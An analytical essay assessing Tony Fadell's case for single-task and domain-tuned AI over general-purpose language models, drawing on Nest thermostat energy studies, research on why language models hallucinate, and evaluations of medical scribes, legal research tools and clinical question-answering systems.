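# Tony Fadell's case for specialized AI over general-purpose language models

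## What Fadell argues

Tony Fadell is an engineer and investor who led the development of the iPod at Apple and helped create the iPhone. He later co-founded Nest, which released its first product, a thermostat that learned its owner's habits, in 2011. Google bought Nest for $3.2 billion in 2014 (Reisinger, 2017, *Here's What iPod and Nest Creator Tony Fadell Says About Apple*). Fadell now runs Build Collective, which the podcast Design Better describes as an investment and advisory firm. In talks and interviews since 2024, he has argued that AI made for one job is more useful, and deserves more trust, than the general-purpose models behind the best-known chatbots.

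Large language models (LLMs) learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so they can produce text on almost any subject. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use general-purpose models, each of which handles many unrelated tasks. Their best-known fault is hallucination, which is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis in its source. Fortune (2023) gave the usual explanation, that ChatGPT predicts the next word from patterns and so writes whatever fits the pattern, true or not. The same article quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who said that the fault "isn't fixable". Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the explanation still matters because much of Fadell's case depends on whether a narrower model removes the cause of hallucinations or only makes them rarer.

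### The know-it-all

Fadell argued bluntly for specialized AI on 29 October 2024 at Disrupt, the technology site TechCrunch's annual conference. Benzinga's *iPod Co-Creator Tony Fadell Dismisses ChatGPT Type LLMs* (2024) reports that he called LLMs "know-it-alls" and said they had a use in areas such as entertainment but made too many errors for universal adoption. Instead, he proposed artificial specific intelligence, his name for AI that does a single task. (The abbreviation "ASI" usually stands for artificial superintelligence.) He said such models "don't hallucinate" and attributed the push for general ones to "trying to make science fiction happen".

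A year later, at the ScaleUp:AI conference in October 2025, Fadell turned the insult into something closer to an argument. He described the know-it-all as a type of person he would never hire, one who says all the right things until somebody looks behind the scenes, according to *From software to hardware* (2026), an account of the session published by the conference's host, the investment firm Insight Partners. He repeated the comparison in January 2026 on the Newcomer Podcast, in *Tony Fadell Unfiltered on Apple, OpenAI & the Next Big Device* (2026), and added that a decent employee admits ignorance and ChatGPT never does.

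Fadell's reasoning is roughly that a general-purpose model answers every question, rightly or wrongly, so users can't tell which answers to check. Buyers can't rely on failure statistics either, because, as Fadell said at ScaleUp:AI, "we don't have all the stats of where it doesn't work". This hardly matters for a photo filter, but it matters a lot for a financial assistant, a legal tool or a medical scribe (software that writes up a doctor's consultation), because the company using it risks its reputation on output it cannot vouch for. A model that covers one field is supposed to avoid these problems because it declines questions outside that field, and its makers understand its narrow training data and can count its errors.

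Measuring error rates is probably the most important part of Fadell's case. To state an error rate, a company needs a defined task and a way to mark the answers. A system that detects whether there is a person in a picture meets both requirements. A vendor whose system helps with whatever the user brings has neither, and could run a thousand tests without learning how it will do on the next customer's question. But the advantage comes from the job as much as from the model. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model for one fixed purpose, such as assigning insurance codes to treatments, can mark its answers in the same way. The demand for measured error rates is therefore a good argument for narrow *uses* of AI, but only a partial one for narrow models.

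### Two meanings of "specialized"

Fadell applies the idea of specialization to two quite different kinds of system, and he moves between them without warning.

One kind is the single-task model, which can give only a fixed kind of output. Fadell's standard example is the Nest thermostat, which produced temperature settings. At Disrupt he also praised an 8-megabyte model from the company Plumerai that recognizes people in video, according to the machine-made summary of the session in Recall's *Nest founder Tony Fadell on next generation of promising deep tech startups* (2024). The other kind is the domain-tuned language model, an LLM with extra training, documents or limits for one field, such as medicine or law. It still produces free text. On the Newcomer podcast Fadell called for "de-scoped" LLMs, meaning ones cut down to one subject and trained on material specific to it. He also wanted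 guardrails, the rules or filters that limit what a system will answer or do. His example was Nabla, a company in the medical field whose products have tight limits on what they will answer.

The 2024 claim that specialized models "don't hallucinate" holds for single-task models in a fairly narrow sense. A person detector has two possible outputs, so it cannot invent a court case or a drug dose. But it may report a person when the camera shows a coat on a chair, and one could fairly call that a false statement presented as fact.

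The claim doesn't follow for domain-tuned language models. An AI medical scribe writes by the same word-by-word prediction as ChatGPT, and nothing in that process stops it from adding a symptom that the patient never mentioned. Guardrails help with questions outside the field because the system can refuse them, but any answer it does give still comes from the same kind of process. Extra medical training may well make false sentences less common, but finding out how much less common requires testing.

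Fadell's account of why LLMs hallucinate obscures this difference. He told the Newcomer podcast that the huge models go wrong because they cannot tell whether a question is medical, legal or something else. If that were the only cause, restricting a model to one subject would solve the problem. Fortune gave a different explanation, which is that models are designed to produce plausible text, and plausible text is sometimes false. On that view, a model trained only on cardiology can still produce a plausible falsehood about the heart. Both causes seem likely to contribute. The first fully supports Fadell's remedy but the second supports it only in part, and his wording has shifted accordingly. In 2024 he said specialized models "don't hallucinate"; at ScaleUp:AI he said AI with good context "hallucinates less"; and in January 2026 he again promised consumers an experience "without hallucinations"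 from context-specific LLMs.

### What he wants companies and governments to do

At Disrupt, Fadell called for something like LinkedIn for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. According to Recall's summary, each agent would have a profile showing what its makers trained it on, its limits and its possible biases, which a business could check before "hiring" it. He also wanted governments to require openness about data and errors, and he mentioned doctors who run into hallucinations when they use ChatGPT for patient reports. He made his much-repeated jibe at Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in this context. Sherwood News' *iPod creator Tony Fadell* quotes him as saying that he had worked on AI for fifteen years and was "not just spouting shit", then adding "I'm not Sam Altman" and "You've got to know what you're using."

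The profile idea fits the hiring analogy well, but a profile would be much easier to write for a person detector than for a general-purpose model. An honest profile of the detector might fill half a page, covering the kinds of camera, the lighting, and the rates of false alarms and misses. There is no obvious point at which a list of what somebody might want to know about a general-purpose model would be complete. Fadell could reply that this is exactly his complaint. Still, a partial profile is better than none, and the proposal doesn't require the agent to be a specialist.

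Fadell also advises founders to start using AI in what he calls the back of the house, meaning internal operations. He told the ScaleUp:AI audience that customer support run by AI is "absolutely horrible" for anyone with a problem, and that founders underestimate how much one bad exchange can hurt a brand. Where AI replaces a person's work, he thinks a human should review the output before any customer sees it. He named medical scribing and insurance coding as the uses with the best returns, and in both the AI never talks to the end user.

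This is sensible advice, but it has little to do with specialization. Human review catches a general-purpose model's errors just as it catches a specialized model's, provided the reviewer has the time and knowledge to spot them. Review also makes the success stories harder to interpret, because if a scribe does well in a setting where a doctor reads every note, the doctor deserves some of the credit.

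### From narrow models to more context

By January 2026 Fadell was giving as much weight to context, his word for the information a system has about the user and the situation, as to narrowness. On the Newcomer Podcast he divided context into a record of what the person has done, such as email, photos and files, and readings of what the person is doing now, such as location, time of day, weather, sound, camera images and nearby devices. A system with all of this can interpret a question of two or three words, as a friend in the same room would. Users of the older voice assistants Siri and Alexa had to spell everything out.

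Adding context is a different remedy from narrowing the model, which limits the range of questions a system will take. Context reduces the number of things a question could mean, and it does so for general-purpose models as well as specialized ones. Fadell said that it improves "any kind of LLM". An assistant that draws on its owner's calendar, location and conversations is very different from a single-purpose product like a thermostat, so the more he stresses context, the less his position depends on each system having only one job.

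Fadell at least partly reconciles the two ideas by expecting many models, whereas the industry talks of one. The lowest level would run in devices such as earbuds and separate signal from noise, for instance by cancelling background sound or focusing on one speaker. A second level, on the same device or on a phone, would label and interpret the input. A third level would handle reasoning. A background agent would track which device and user it is dealing with and adjust its behavior to suit them. He also expects LLMs to work alongside world models, which represent how physical things behave rather than how text continues. The language model would then handle language and leave chemistry or physics to a model that contains the actual rules. Fadell compared the arrangement to the different centers of the brain and said that self-driving cars already demonstrate it.

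Such a system would look general from the outside, and Fadell wants one. He described the assistant in the film *Her* as what everybody is after, but said "we don't have the technology yet" and concluded that "we have to creep into it" through LLMs for particular applications. This position is milder than the 2024 slogan. Specialization becomes the way to build reliable products now, and the specialized systems can later be combined into something broader. This also makes the argument depend on the date, since every improvement in general-purpose models shortens the period for which the advice holds.

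Fadell then set out the many-device idea in a column for the technology site CNET. The passages excerpted in 9to5Mac's *Our choice of AI assistant really matters, says Tony Fadell* describe a "Federation of Devices": the phone has the owner's location, the watch has the heart rate, the laptop has the calendar, and the glasses can register who the owner is talking to. No single cloud service has all of this information, he argued, so whoever controls the federation can build the most trusted assistant. In the same column, he worried that a successful assistant, one that is always available, endlessly patient and never judgmental, might be "too powerful and addictive in ways we haven't fully reckoned with".

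Asking for both more context and more trust is difficult because context is personal data. Fadell told the Newcomer podcast that most people want to know what a company is doing with theirs. He gave his answer at MIT Future Fest, held from 30 September to 4 October 2026. TechCrunch reported the talk, and the Chinese trade site RFID世界网 relayed that report in *iPod之父：为什么我认为苹果依然会引领AI硬件时代？* (2026). Fadell showed three discontinued AI gadgets, the Rabbit R1, the Humane Ai Pin and the Limitless pendant, and said that none had met a real need. He described how long it had taken him to trust a human assistant with his most sensitive data and his bank. An AI agent would have to earn the same trust, so security comes first, and he predicted that successful agents would have to run on the device itself. Apple was the only company he could think of that might manage this, though he conceded that it lacked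 some of the AI technology. His position was stricter than in January, when he had included the cloud among the layers that would work together.

In November Fadell applied the context argument to OpenAI, which is developing a device with Apple's former design chief, Jony Ive. He told Edwards (2026), in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, that OpenAI needs hardware because Apple's privacy rules keep it from reading the iPhone's sensors. He described a smartphone without a screen that would collect sound, images and location and send them through the owner's phone to AI agents in the cloud or in an app. This is his inference about OpenAI's motives, and he had already said much the same at ScaleUp:AI. If he is right, OpenAI is trying to improve a general-purpose model by a method that Fadell recommends.

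### His investments

Fadell invests in the kind of AI he recommends. Insight Partners puts Build Collective's portfolio at about 150 companies, including some in medical imaging and clinical documentation. He said on the Newcomer podcast that "we're invested" in Nabla and that he sits on the board of Orionis Biosciences, which uses AI to discover drugs. He has also backed a relationship-coaching product tuned on real therapeutic data. At Disrupt, he named Plumerai and Orionis as companies whose years of patient work were paying off.

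The most recent case is Smartex, a Portuguese startup whose cameras check fabric for defects as it moves through a textile machine. Stan (2026) reports in *Tony Fadell chairs AI fabric startup Smartex* that Fadell has become its chair and invested about $10 million, and that Build Collective co-led a $24.7 million funding round in 2022. Smartex trains its system on 50 billion fabric images, and the system has to allow for lighting, speed and each client's standards. Inspecting fabric is a good example of a narrow task with output that people can check.

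These holdings don't make the argument wrong. Fadell was selling single-task AI in 2011, long before the LLM boom, and he may well invest in specialized AI because he believes in it. His interests also don't all favor specialized AI. He works with Menlo Micro, whose products include switches for AI data centers, and which presumably gains when companies build more of them. Readers also don't have to trust Fadell to accept that a person detector cannot invent a court case.

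Fadell supports his case largely with examples from companies he founded or partly owns. He picks the ones that work, although he estimated at Disrupt that some 80 to 85% of venture portfolios end in a loss or a write-off. When he says that the firms he backs have rigorous tools for measuring accuracy, a buyer should ask for the measurements. Stan's report on Smartex includes the company's claim that its system works three times faster than a human inspector, and its chief executive's estimate that H&M, an investor and early customer, could save about $100 million a year. The report does not give an error rate, which Fadell wants other AI companies to publish.

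## The Nest thermostat as evidence

Fadell's best-known example of single-task AI is his own product. According to Insight Partners' account of his ScaleUp:AI talk, the 2011 thermostat was arguably the first consumer product with real AI in it. Fadell said Nest hadn't advertised it that way because "people would be scared." He made much the same claim on a podcast after he left the company, saying, "We were doing AI before anyone was talking about it" (Greentech Media, *After Leaving Nest, Tony Fadell Talks Apple, Steve Jobs, Tesla*).

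In these remarks, Fadell cites the thermostat more to establish his credentials than to illustrate his argument in detail. But it can also serve as a test of that argument, because utilities and university researchers have studied how well it worked.

### How the thermostat learns

An ordinary programmable thermostat follows a schedule its owner enters by hand, and many owners never enter one. Nest Labs' *Energy Savings from the Nest Learning Thermostat* (2015) cites research showing that 42% of US households had a programmable thermostat in 2008, but fewer than half of those devices were running a program. The Nest builds the schedule itself from the changes people make when they feel too hot or too cold.

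Nest called this feature Auto-Schedule. At first every change goes into the schedule, but over time only patterns of changes do, according to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*. Google explains in *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* that after the initial learning, people have to make a change on more than one day for it to affect the schedule. The thermostat starts a new seven-day period of sensitive learning when an owner first switches from heating to cooling. Google describes the method only as a set of algorithms with "weighted pattern recognition", which doesn't specify exactly how much repetition makes a pattern.

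The thermostat also estimates whether anyone is home. The original model had a motion sensor, and after about two hours without movement it switched to an energy-saving temperature the owner had chosen. This feature, Auto-Away, was one of two that *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) examined closely. Finally, the thermostat estimates how long the house takes to reach a chosen temperature. It needs up to a week to learn this, since drafty and well-insulated houses heat and cool at different rates.

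Suppose a household installs the thermostat on a Monday in January. The thermostat holds 68°F until somebody changes it. The family turns it down to 62 at bedtime, up to 69 at 6:30 on Tuesday morning, down again when they leave for work and back up at 6 in the evening. By Thursday the house warms up in the morning without anyone touching the dial. By the weekend the device has recorded the house warming by about 4 degrees an hour, so it can estimate that heating it from 62 to 69 will take an hour and three quarters.

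On Friday evening, however, a visiting grandmother feels cold and sets the temperature to 74. The thermostat adds that to the schedule too, and may heat the house to 74 on a later evening after she has left. On Sunday the family watches a long film in a room the motion sensor doesn't cover. After two hours the thermostat treats the house as empty and lets it cool.

### Wrong settings without inventions

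Like the person detector, the thermostat can't invent facts, because its only outputs are a temperature within a fixed range and a command to heat or cool. This is true even if it is badly designed or learns poorly.

But each setting depends on a guess about people, and that guess can be wrong even when the temperature is ordinary. The grandmother's 74 degrees is a valid setting that nobody wants. Requiring a change to be repeated on more than one day prevents many of these mistakes, but not all, because a guest who stays for a week produces a real pattern that ends when she leaves.

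Yang and Newman's study includes a similar case. They interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had installed a Nest, and ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. One man had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked hot weather. The thermostat then treated the lower setting as a daily preference. He had been content with the device in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it.

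Nine participants, many of whom kept regular hours, said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, but eight said the learning did not work well. Auto-Away sometimes turned on while people were home. One participant, working at home in hot weather, found that the house had warmed to about 80°F because the thermostat had not detected him. He switched the feature off, but later regretted it when the air conditioning ran all day in an empty house. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away failed to turn on while people were out, which wasted energy.

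The participants also had trouble telling why the thermostat did what it did. One deleted some unwanted settings, found that the thermostat had stopped learning, and thought it was his own fault. Another wrote that Nest's instructions "basically ask for trust, (perhaps before trust is earned)". A third called the device "arrogant" because it overrode his choices, which is similar to what Fadell says about ChatGPT. A thermostat can't display "I don't know" unless its designers add that option. The Nest's narrow task made its possible outputs easy to list, but users still couldn't predict which one they would get.

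Fadell could fairly answer that the first Nest lacked context, and the study partly supports him. The thermostat learned preferences only from changes to the controls, and Yang and Newman list other information it could have used, such as humidity, outdoor temperature and the presence of guests. But they doubt that more sensors would solve the problem, because some behavior is unpredictable and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They suggest letting people flag an exception, so that the device makes the change without learning from it. In the grandmother's case, that would probably help more than another sensor.

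This was a small study of the first model, and its participants were mostly well-off, technically skilled men. Most liked the Nest overall, largely for its design and remote control, and many left the learning feature on and corrected its mistakes by hand.

### Whether it saved energy

The Nest cost $249 at launch, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost about $30 to $40. Nest Labs compared customers' energy bills before and after installation, adjusting for the weather and using customers of the same bill-tracking service who had no Nest as a comparison group. Gas savings in 735 homes averaged 9.6% of previous heating use, and electricity savings in 624 homes averaged 17.5% of previous heating and cooling use. The company estimated that a typical home with gas heating and central air conditioning would save $131 to $145 a year, enough to recover the purchase price in under two years.

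The weakness of this design is that people chose whether to buy a Nest, and buyers may differ from other people in ways that affect their bills. Nest Labs acknowledged the problem and argued that any bias probably made the savings look smaller than they were.

Two outside organizations ran pilots that did not rely on Nest's own analysis. The nonprofit Energy Trust of Oregon paid for Nests in 185 homes with heat pumps, and electricity use for heating fell by 12%. The evaluation attributed much of the reduction to a feature that manages heat pumps, which is separate from learning the owner's habits.

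In a comparison more useful for Fadell's purposes, a contractor for the Indiana utility Vectren installed 300 Nests and 300 ordinary programmable thermostats. The Nest homes saved 12.5% of their heating gas and the others saved 5.0%. Cooling savings were 13.9% and 13.1%, too close and too uncertain to show a difference between the devices. The contractor had also set up the ordinary thermostats, so they started out better configured than many do. So the Nest probably did have an advantage in winter, but the pilot can't show how much of it came from learning rather than motion sensing or easier controls.

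Google Nest (2024) collected eight independent US studies, including these pilots, and reported average savings of 10% for heating and 13% for cooling. It weighted the studies equally. Weighting them by number of homes would lower the heating average to about 9%, because the largest study, in mild Southern California, found only 5%. Google left out evaluations of utilities' rebate programs, some of which found low or even negative savings. It argued that people who buy smart thermostats are also more likely to have a baby, extend the house or buy an electric car, all of which raise energy use. That objection is reasonable, but Google sells thermostats and chose which studies to count.

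The most convincing evidence for the software comes from trials of a later feature, Seasonal Savings, which makes a series of very small changes to the schedule at the start of summer and winter. Google tested it in large randomized trials. Across 33 summer and 24 winter deployments, which targeted 1.9 million thermostats in all, it saved an average of 3.3% on cooling and 4.1% on heating. These results support the claim that a narrow algorithm can do measurable good. They also suggest that the existing schedules, many of which the thermostats had presumably learned, were less efficient than they could have been.

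A randomized study of a different thermostat had much worse results. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) assigned 1,385 volunteer households in California either to receive a free Honeywell smart thermostat or to keep their old one, and tracked their energy use for up to 18 months. Households with the smart thermostat used 0.09% less electricity and 1.70% more gas, and neither difference was statistically significant. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas.

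These percentages are shares of a household's total use, whereas Nest's are shares of heating and cooling use only. As shares of total use, Nest Labs' savings are about 5% for electricity and 7% for gas, so the two sets of results still differ widely. Brandon and colleagues attribute their result to how people used the thermostat. Logs from 372 households recorded nearly 1.7 manual overrides a day, usually to a less efficient setting. They also criticize the Nest analysis for giving no evidence that its comparison group shows how much energy buyers would have used without a Nest.

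Their experiment doesn't refute the Nest studies, because it didn't test Nest's way of learning habits. The Honeywell device learned how a house heats and cools but relied on people to program a schedule. The finding about overrides is still relevant, since a Nest owner can turn up the heat just as easily, and the Nest may then learn the wasteful setting. Yang and Newman likewise thought the savings they saw came mainly from people who watched their energy use. One participant raised his cooling setting by one degree after seeing how long the air conditioner ran, which cut its running time from ten or more hours a day to six or seven.

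Together, the studies make it likely that the Nest saved many homes a moderate amount on heating, but they provide much less evidence about whether the AI was responsible.

### Failures that had little to do with learning

Nest's second product, the smoke and carbon monoxide alarm Nest Protect, originally let people silence it with a wave of the hand. Lashinsky (2014) reported in *Is Tony Fadell the next Steve Jobs or … the next Larry Page?* that in 2014 Nest found a defect in 440,000 of the alarms that could lead users to turn them off by accident. The company temporarily halted sales and disabled the gesture feature with a software update.

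The alarm could misread an ordinary movement as a command, a fault it hadn't learned from its owners. It could only keep sounding or go quiet, but going quiet during a fire could cost lives. A device with few outputs can make fewer kinds of mistake, but one of them can still do serious harm.

In January 2016, a software fault in the Nest thermostat left some homes cold. A connected thermostat with no AI could have failed in the same way, so it would be unfair to count the failure against specialized AI. It is still a reason not to trust a device merely because its job is simple.

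### How far one thermostat supports the argument

The Nest shows that single-task AI can be useful. It gives weaker support to Fadell's view that a narrow product's makers can readily count its errors, because even a thermostat can be hard to evaluate. Nest could in principle have published how often Auto-Away mistook an occupied house for an empty one. But customers wanted to know how much they would save, and that is still uncertain after pilots in several states and much argument about comparison groups.

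A thermostat's errors are also unusually easy to tolerate. They mostly cause discomfort or waste, and the person who notices one can correct it by turning a dial. By contrast, a false sentence in a medical note may look like every other sentence, and the patient may never see it. The Nest also had no general-purpose rival in 2011, so its record cannot show that a specialized system beats a general one, and it provides almost no evidence about domain-tuned language models.

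Nest's history also offers little support for Fadell's hope of combining many specialized systems. He told the Newcomer Podcast in January 2026 that the smart home most people imagine was still five or six years away, although Nest had the vision for it in 2010 and 2011. Thread, a wireless network for household devices that he says Nest basically invented, began in 2011 and was only becoming ready at the time of the interview. He also said that there was "absolutely no money" in the sensors and smart plugs such a home needs, and that designers tend to build for themselves and forget that everyone else in the house wants a different button. The thermostat could do its own job within a week of installation, but after fifteen years the work of getting it to operate with everything else in the house is still unfinished.

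## Do specialized models make fewer errors?

Domain-tuned language models are the real test of Fadell's claim that specialized AI doesn't hallucinate because, unlike a thermostat, they can state anything.

### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns the patterns in a very large body of text. Spelling follows patterns, but birthdays do not, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help you predict the next person's.

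Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if every sentence in the training text is true. To write only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. Its error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging a set of statements that is half true and half false. For facts with no pattern, the model would misjudge about half of the set, so its error rate when writing can approach 100%.

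Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to approximate the share of future items that will be new. So about 200 of the next 1,000 birthday questions of the same kind will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. If it guesses one of 365 dates for each, it will probably get at most one right. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" therefore predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will hallucinate on at least 20% of such questions. The model should get Einstein's birthday right, because the training text states it many times.

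Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages it. Suppose the model can narrow each of the 200 unknown birthdays to four equally likely dates. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, guessing earns about 50 points and "I don't know" earns zero. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, guessing gains about 50 points and loses about 150, so "I don't know" scores higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

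Specializing a model does little to reduce errors about rare facts. A model for cardiologists will get few questions about birthdays, but cardiology has its own one-off facts, such as a drug interaction that only one paper describes. Training on more medical text can help by repeating some of these facts, and a search tool can help more by finding the paper. Neither removes the problem entirely, and Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to models that search for documents.

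Narrowing a model's purpose could do much more to improve the scoring. According to the paper, the penalty for a wrong answer would ideally reflect the harm it is likely to cause, but this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the application and the users. A company that sells one product to cardiologists knows its application and its users, so it can decide how confident the system should be before answering, and train and test it accordingly. The maker of a specialized model is therefore better able to build a system that admits when it doesn't know, though nothing forces the maker to do so.

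Fadell is right in one limiting case. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. The thermostat and the person detector are close to this case. The products that doctors and lawyers buy are far from it, and the theorem doesn't predict their error rates because it covers models before any later training.

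### The 90% figure and the medical scribes

Fadell argued in his Disrupt talk that general-purpose models are dangerous. He cited a University of Michigan study that found hallucinations in 90% of patient reports written by ChatGPT and said, "Those could kill people," according to Slashdot's *'I'm Not Just Spouting Shit'* (2024), which summarizes TechCrunch's report.

There seems to be no such study. The most likely source is Burke and Schellmann's *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (2024), an Associated Press investigation of OpenAI's speech-to-text model, Whisper. It came out three days before the talk. A University of Michigan researcher told the reporters that he had found hallucinations in eight out of every ten public-meeting transcripts he inspected, before he began trying to improve the model. If this is what Fadell had in mind, he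 got the percentage, the product and the type of document wrong.

Eight in ten is also the share of transcripts with at least one hallucination, which depends heavily on transcript length. Burke and Schellmann mention another study that found 187 hallucinations in more than 13,000 short, clear audio clips, or about 1.4%. At that rate, a recording as long as 110 clips would have a roughly 80% chance of containing at least one, so the two figures could be consistent. Rare hallucinations can still be serious. Researchers on the second study judged nearly 40% of the hallucinations it found harmful or concerning, and one transcript contained a nonexistent medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

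Whisper is an awkward example for Fadell. It is already specialized, in the sense that it does one job, but its output is free text, so it can still produce sentences that nobody spoke.

Nabla built its medical scribe on Whisper, which is more awkward for Fadell because he has invested in the company and later praised its tight limits. Burke and Schellmann report that Nabla had trained the model further on medical language, and that more than 30,000 clinicians had started using the tool. Nabla knew that Whisper could hallucinate and said it was addressing the problem. It required clinicians to edit and approve each note, but it erased the original audio, citing data safety. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." There may be good privacy reasons for erasing recordings of patients, but doing so makes it much harder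 to produce the error statistics that Fadell wants AI companies to have.

A randomized trial of Nabla began nine days after the AP report. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient doctors at UCLA to spend two months using Nabla, using Microsoft's competing scribe, DAX, or working as usual. Nabla reduced the main outcome, time spent writing each note, by 9.5% relative to the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. The absolute saving was modest, as time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds in the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

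The trial's evidence on accuracy comes from a survey of doctors, who reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. On a five-point scale, they scored Nabla 2.8 and DAX 2.7. The most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health. Both products relied on doctors to catch errors when they read the drafts. Doctors' impressions are a weak measure of omissions in particular, because missing text is easy to overlook. The trial also didn't include a general-purpose model, so it can't show whether Nabla's medical training reduced errors.

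### Legal research tools

A year before Fadell's talk, companies selling AI to lawyers were promising that it wouldn't hallucinate. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations in 2023. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that promise on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and on two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered 202 legal questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

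All three products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for relevant legal documents and then gives them to an LLM along with the question. At least one of these specialized products, Westlaw's, appears to run on a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4.

Access to a legal library helped reduce hallucinations. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on a little over one question in six, and Westlaw's product on one in three. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the study's figure for GPT-4 as 43%. However, GPT-4 had to answer from memory, and the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". That instruction made its answers easier to compare with the others, but it may also have encouraged guessing. A fairer test of Fadell's case would compare the specialized tools with a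 general-purpose model that could search and was free to decline to answer.

Many of the remaining errors involved real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case by a different judge. Westlaw's product generated an answer in which the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which is impossible. These mistakes are harder to catch than an invented case, because a lawyer who clicks the link will find a real case.

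Ask Practical Law AI's result is probably the most relevant to Fadell's case, because the tool had the narrowest library, limited to guidance written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. It gave incomplete answers (refusals or answers without proper citations) to 62% of the questions. Its direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, so it was not reliably declining the questions it would get wrong.

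Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate, 18% incomplete and 17% wrong. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer loses one point, Lexis+ AI earns 48 points per 100 questions. If a lawyer wants only answers that are at least 90% certain, the penalty for a wrong answer is nine points under Kalai and colleagues' scheme. Lexis+ AI then scores minus 88, lower than the zero a tool would get for always saying "I don't know".

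These error rates are out of date, because the researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. But the study is still good evidence that retrieval can reduce hallucinations a lot without eliminating them, and that sellers may claim it eliminates them.

### General-purpose models against medical tools

Medicine has the most direct comparisons, and their results conflict. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that answer doctors' questions. GPT-5 got 96.2% of 500 medical exam questions right, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The gap was larger on HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by doctors. GPT-5 scored 97.0%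 and the two medical products about 75%, but the grader was GPT-4.1, which, like GPT-5, is made by OpenAI.

The same team published an expanded version in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, with newer general-purpose models and 100 questions that doctors had put to a GPT system at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. Twelve doctors rated the answers to these questions without knowing which system had written them. Dennstädt, in *Medicine: Leading LLMs clearly outperform specialized small language models*, reports the following scores:

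| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (% correct) | 94.2 | 97.4 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| HealthBench (out of 100) | 88.0 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| Doctors' own questions (out of 4) | 3.54 | 3.62 | 3.52 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

The results on the doctors' own questions are the most convincing, because general-purpose models may have seen the published test questions in training. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, scored 3.27, about the same as the two specialized products. The doctors found no significant difference in safety among the systems.

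The comparison may not have been entirely fair to the specialized models. Their exam scores match those in the 2025 version to the decimal, which suggests that the researchers reused their answers from autumn 2025 while updating the general-purpose models. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, claiming that they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the lead researchers, replied that the team had followed the disclosure rules and stood by its results.

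*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all three using web search. In the study, 149 doctors judged pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialties. The 620 questions were ones that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence came first on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. On accuracy, doctors preferred it to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and the rest were ties. Averaged over the three competitors, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by about 25 percentage points.

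This is a real win for a specialized product, but the evidence has some obvious weaknesses. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company ran the survey and paid the doctors. However, the authors had no affiliation with the company, and an independent statistician analyzed the data with the systems' names hidden. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of those who did had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among the others. Every system also did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter one.

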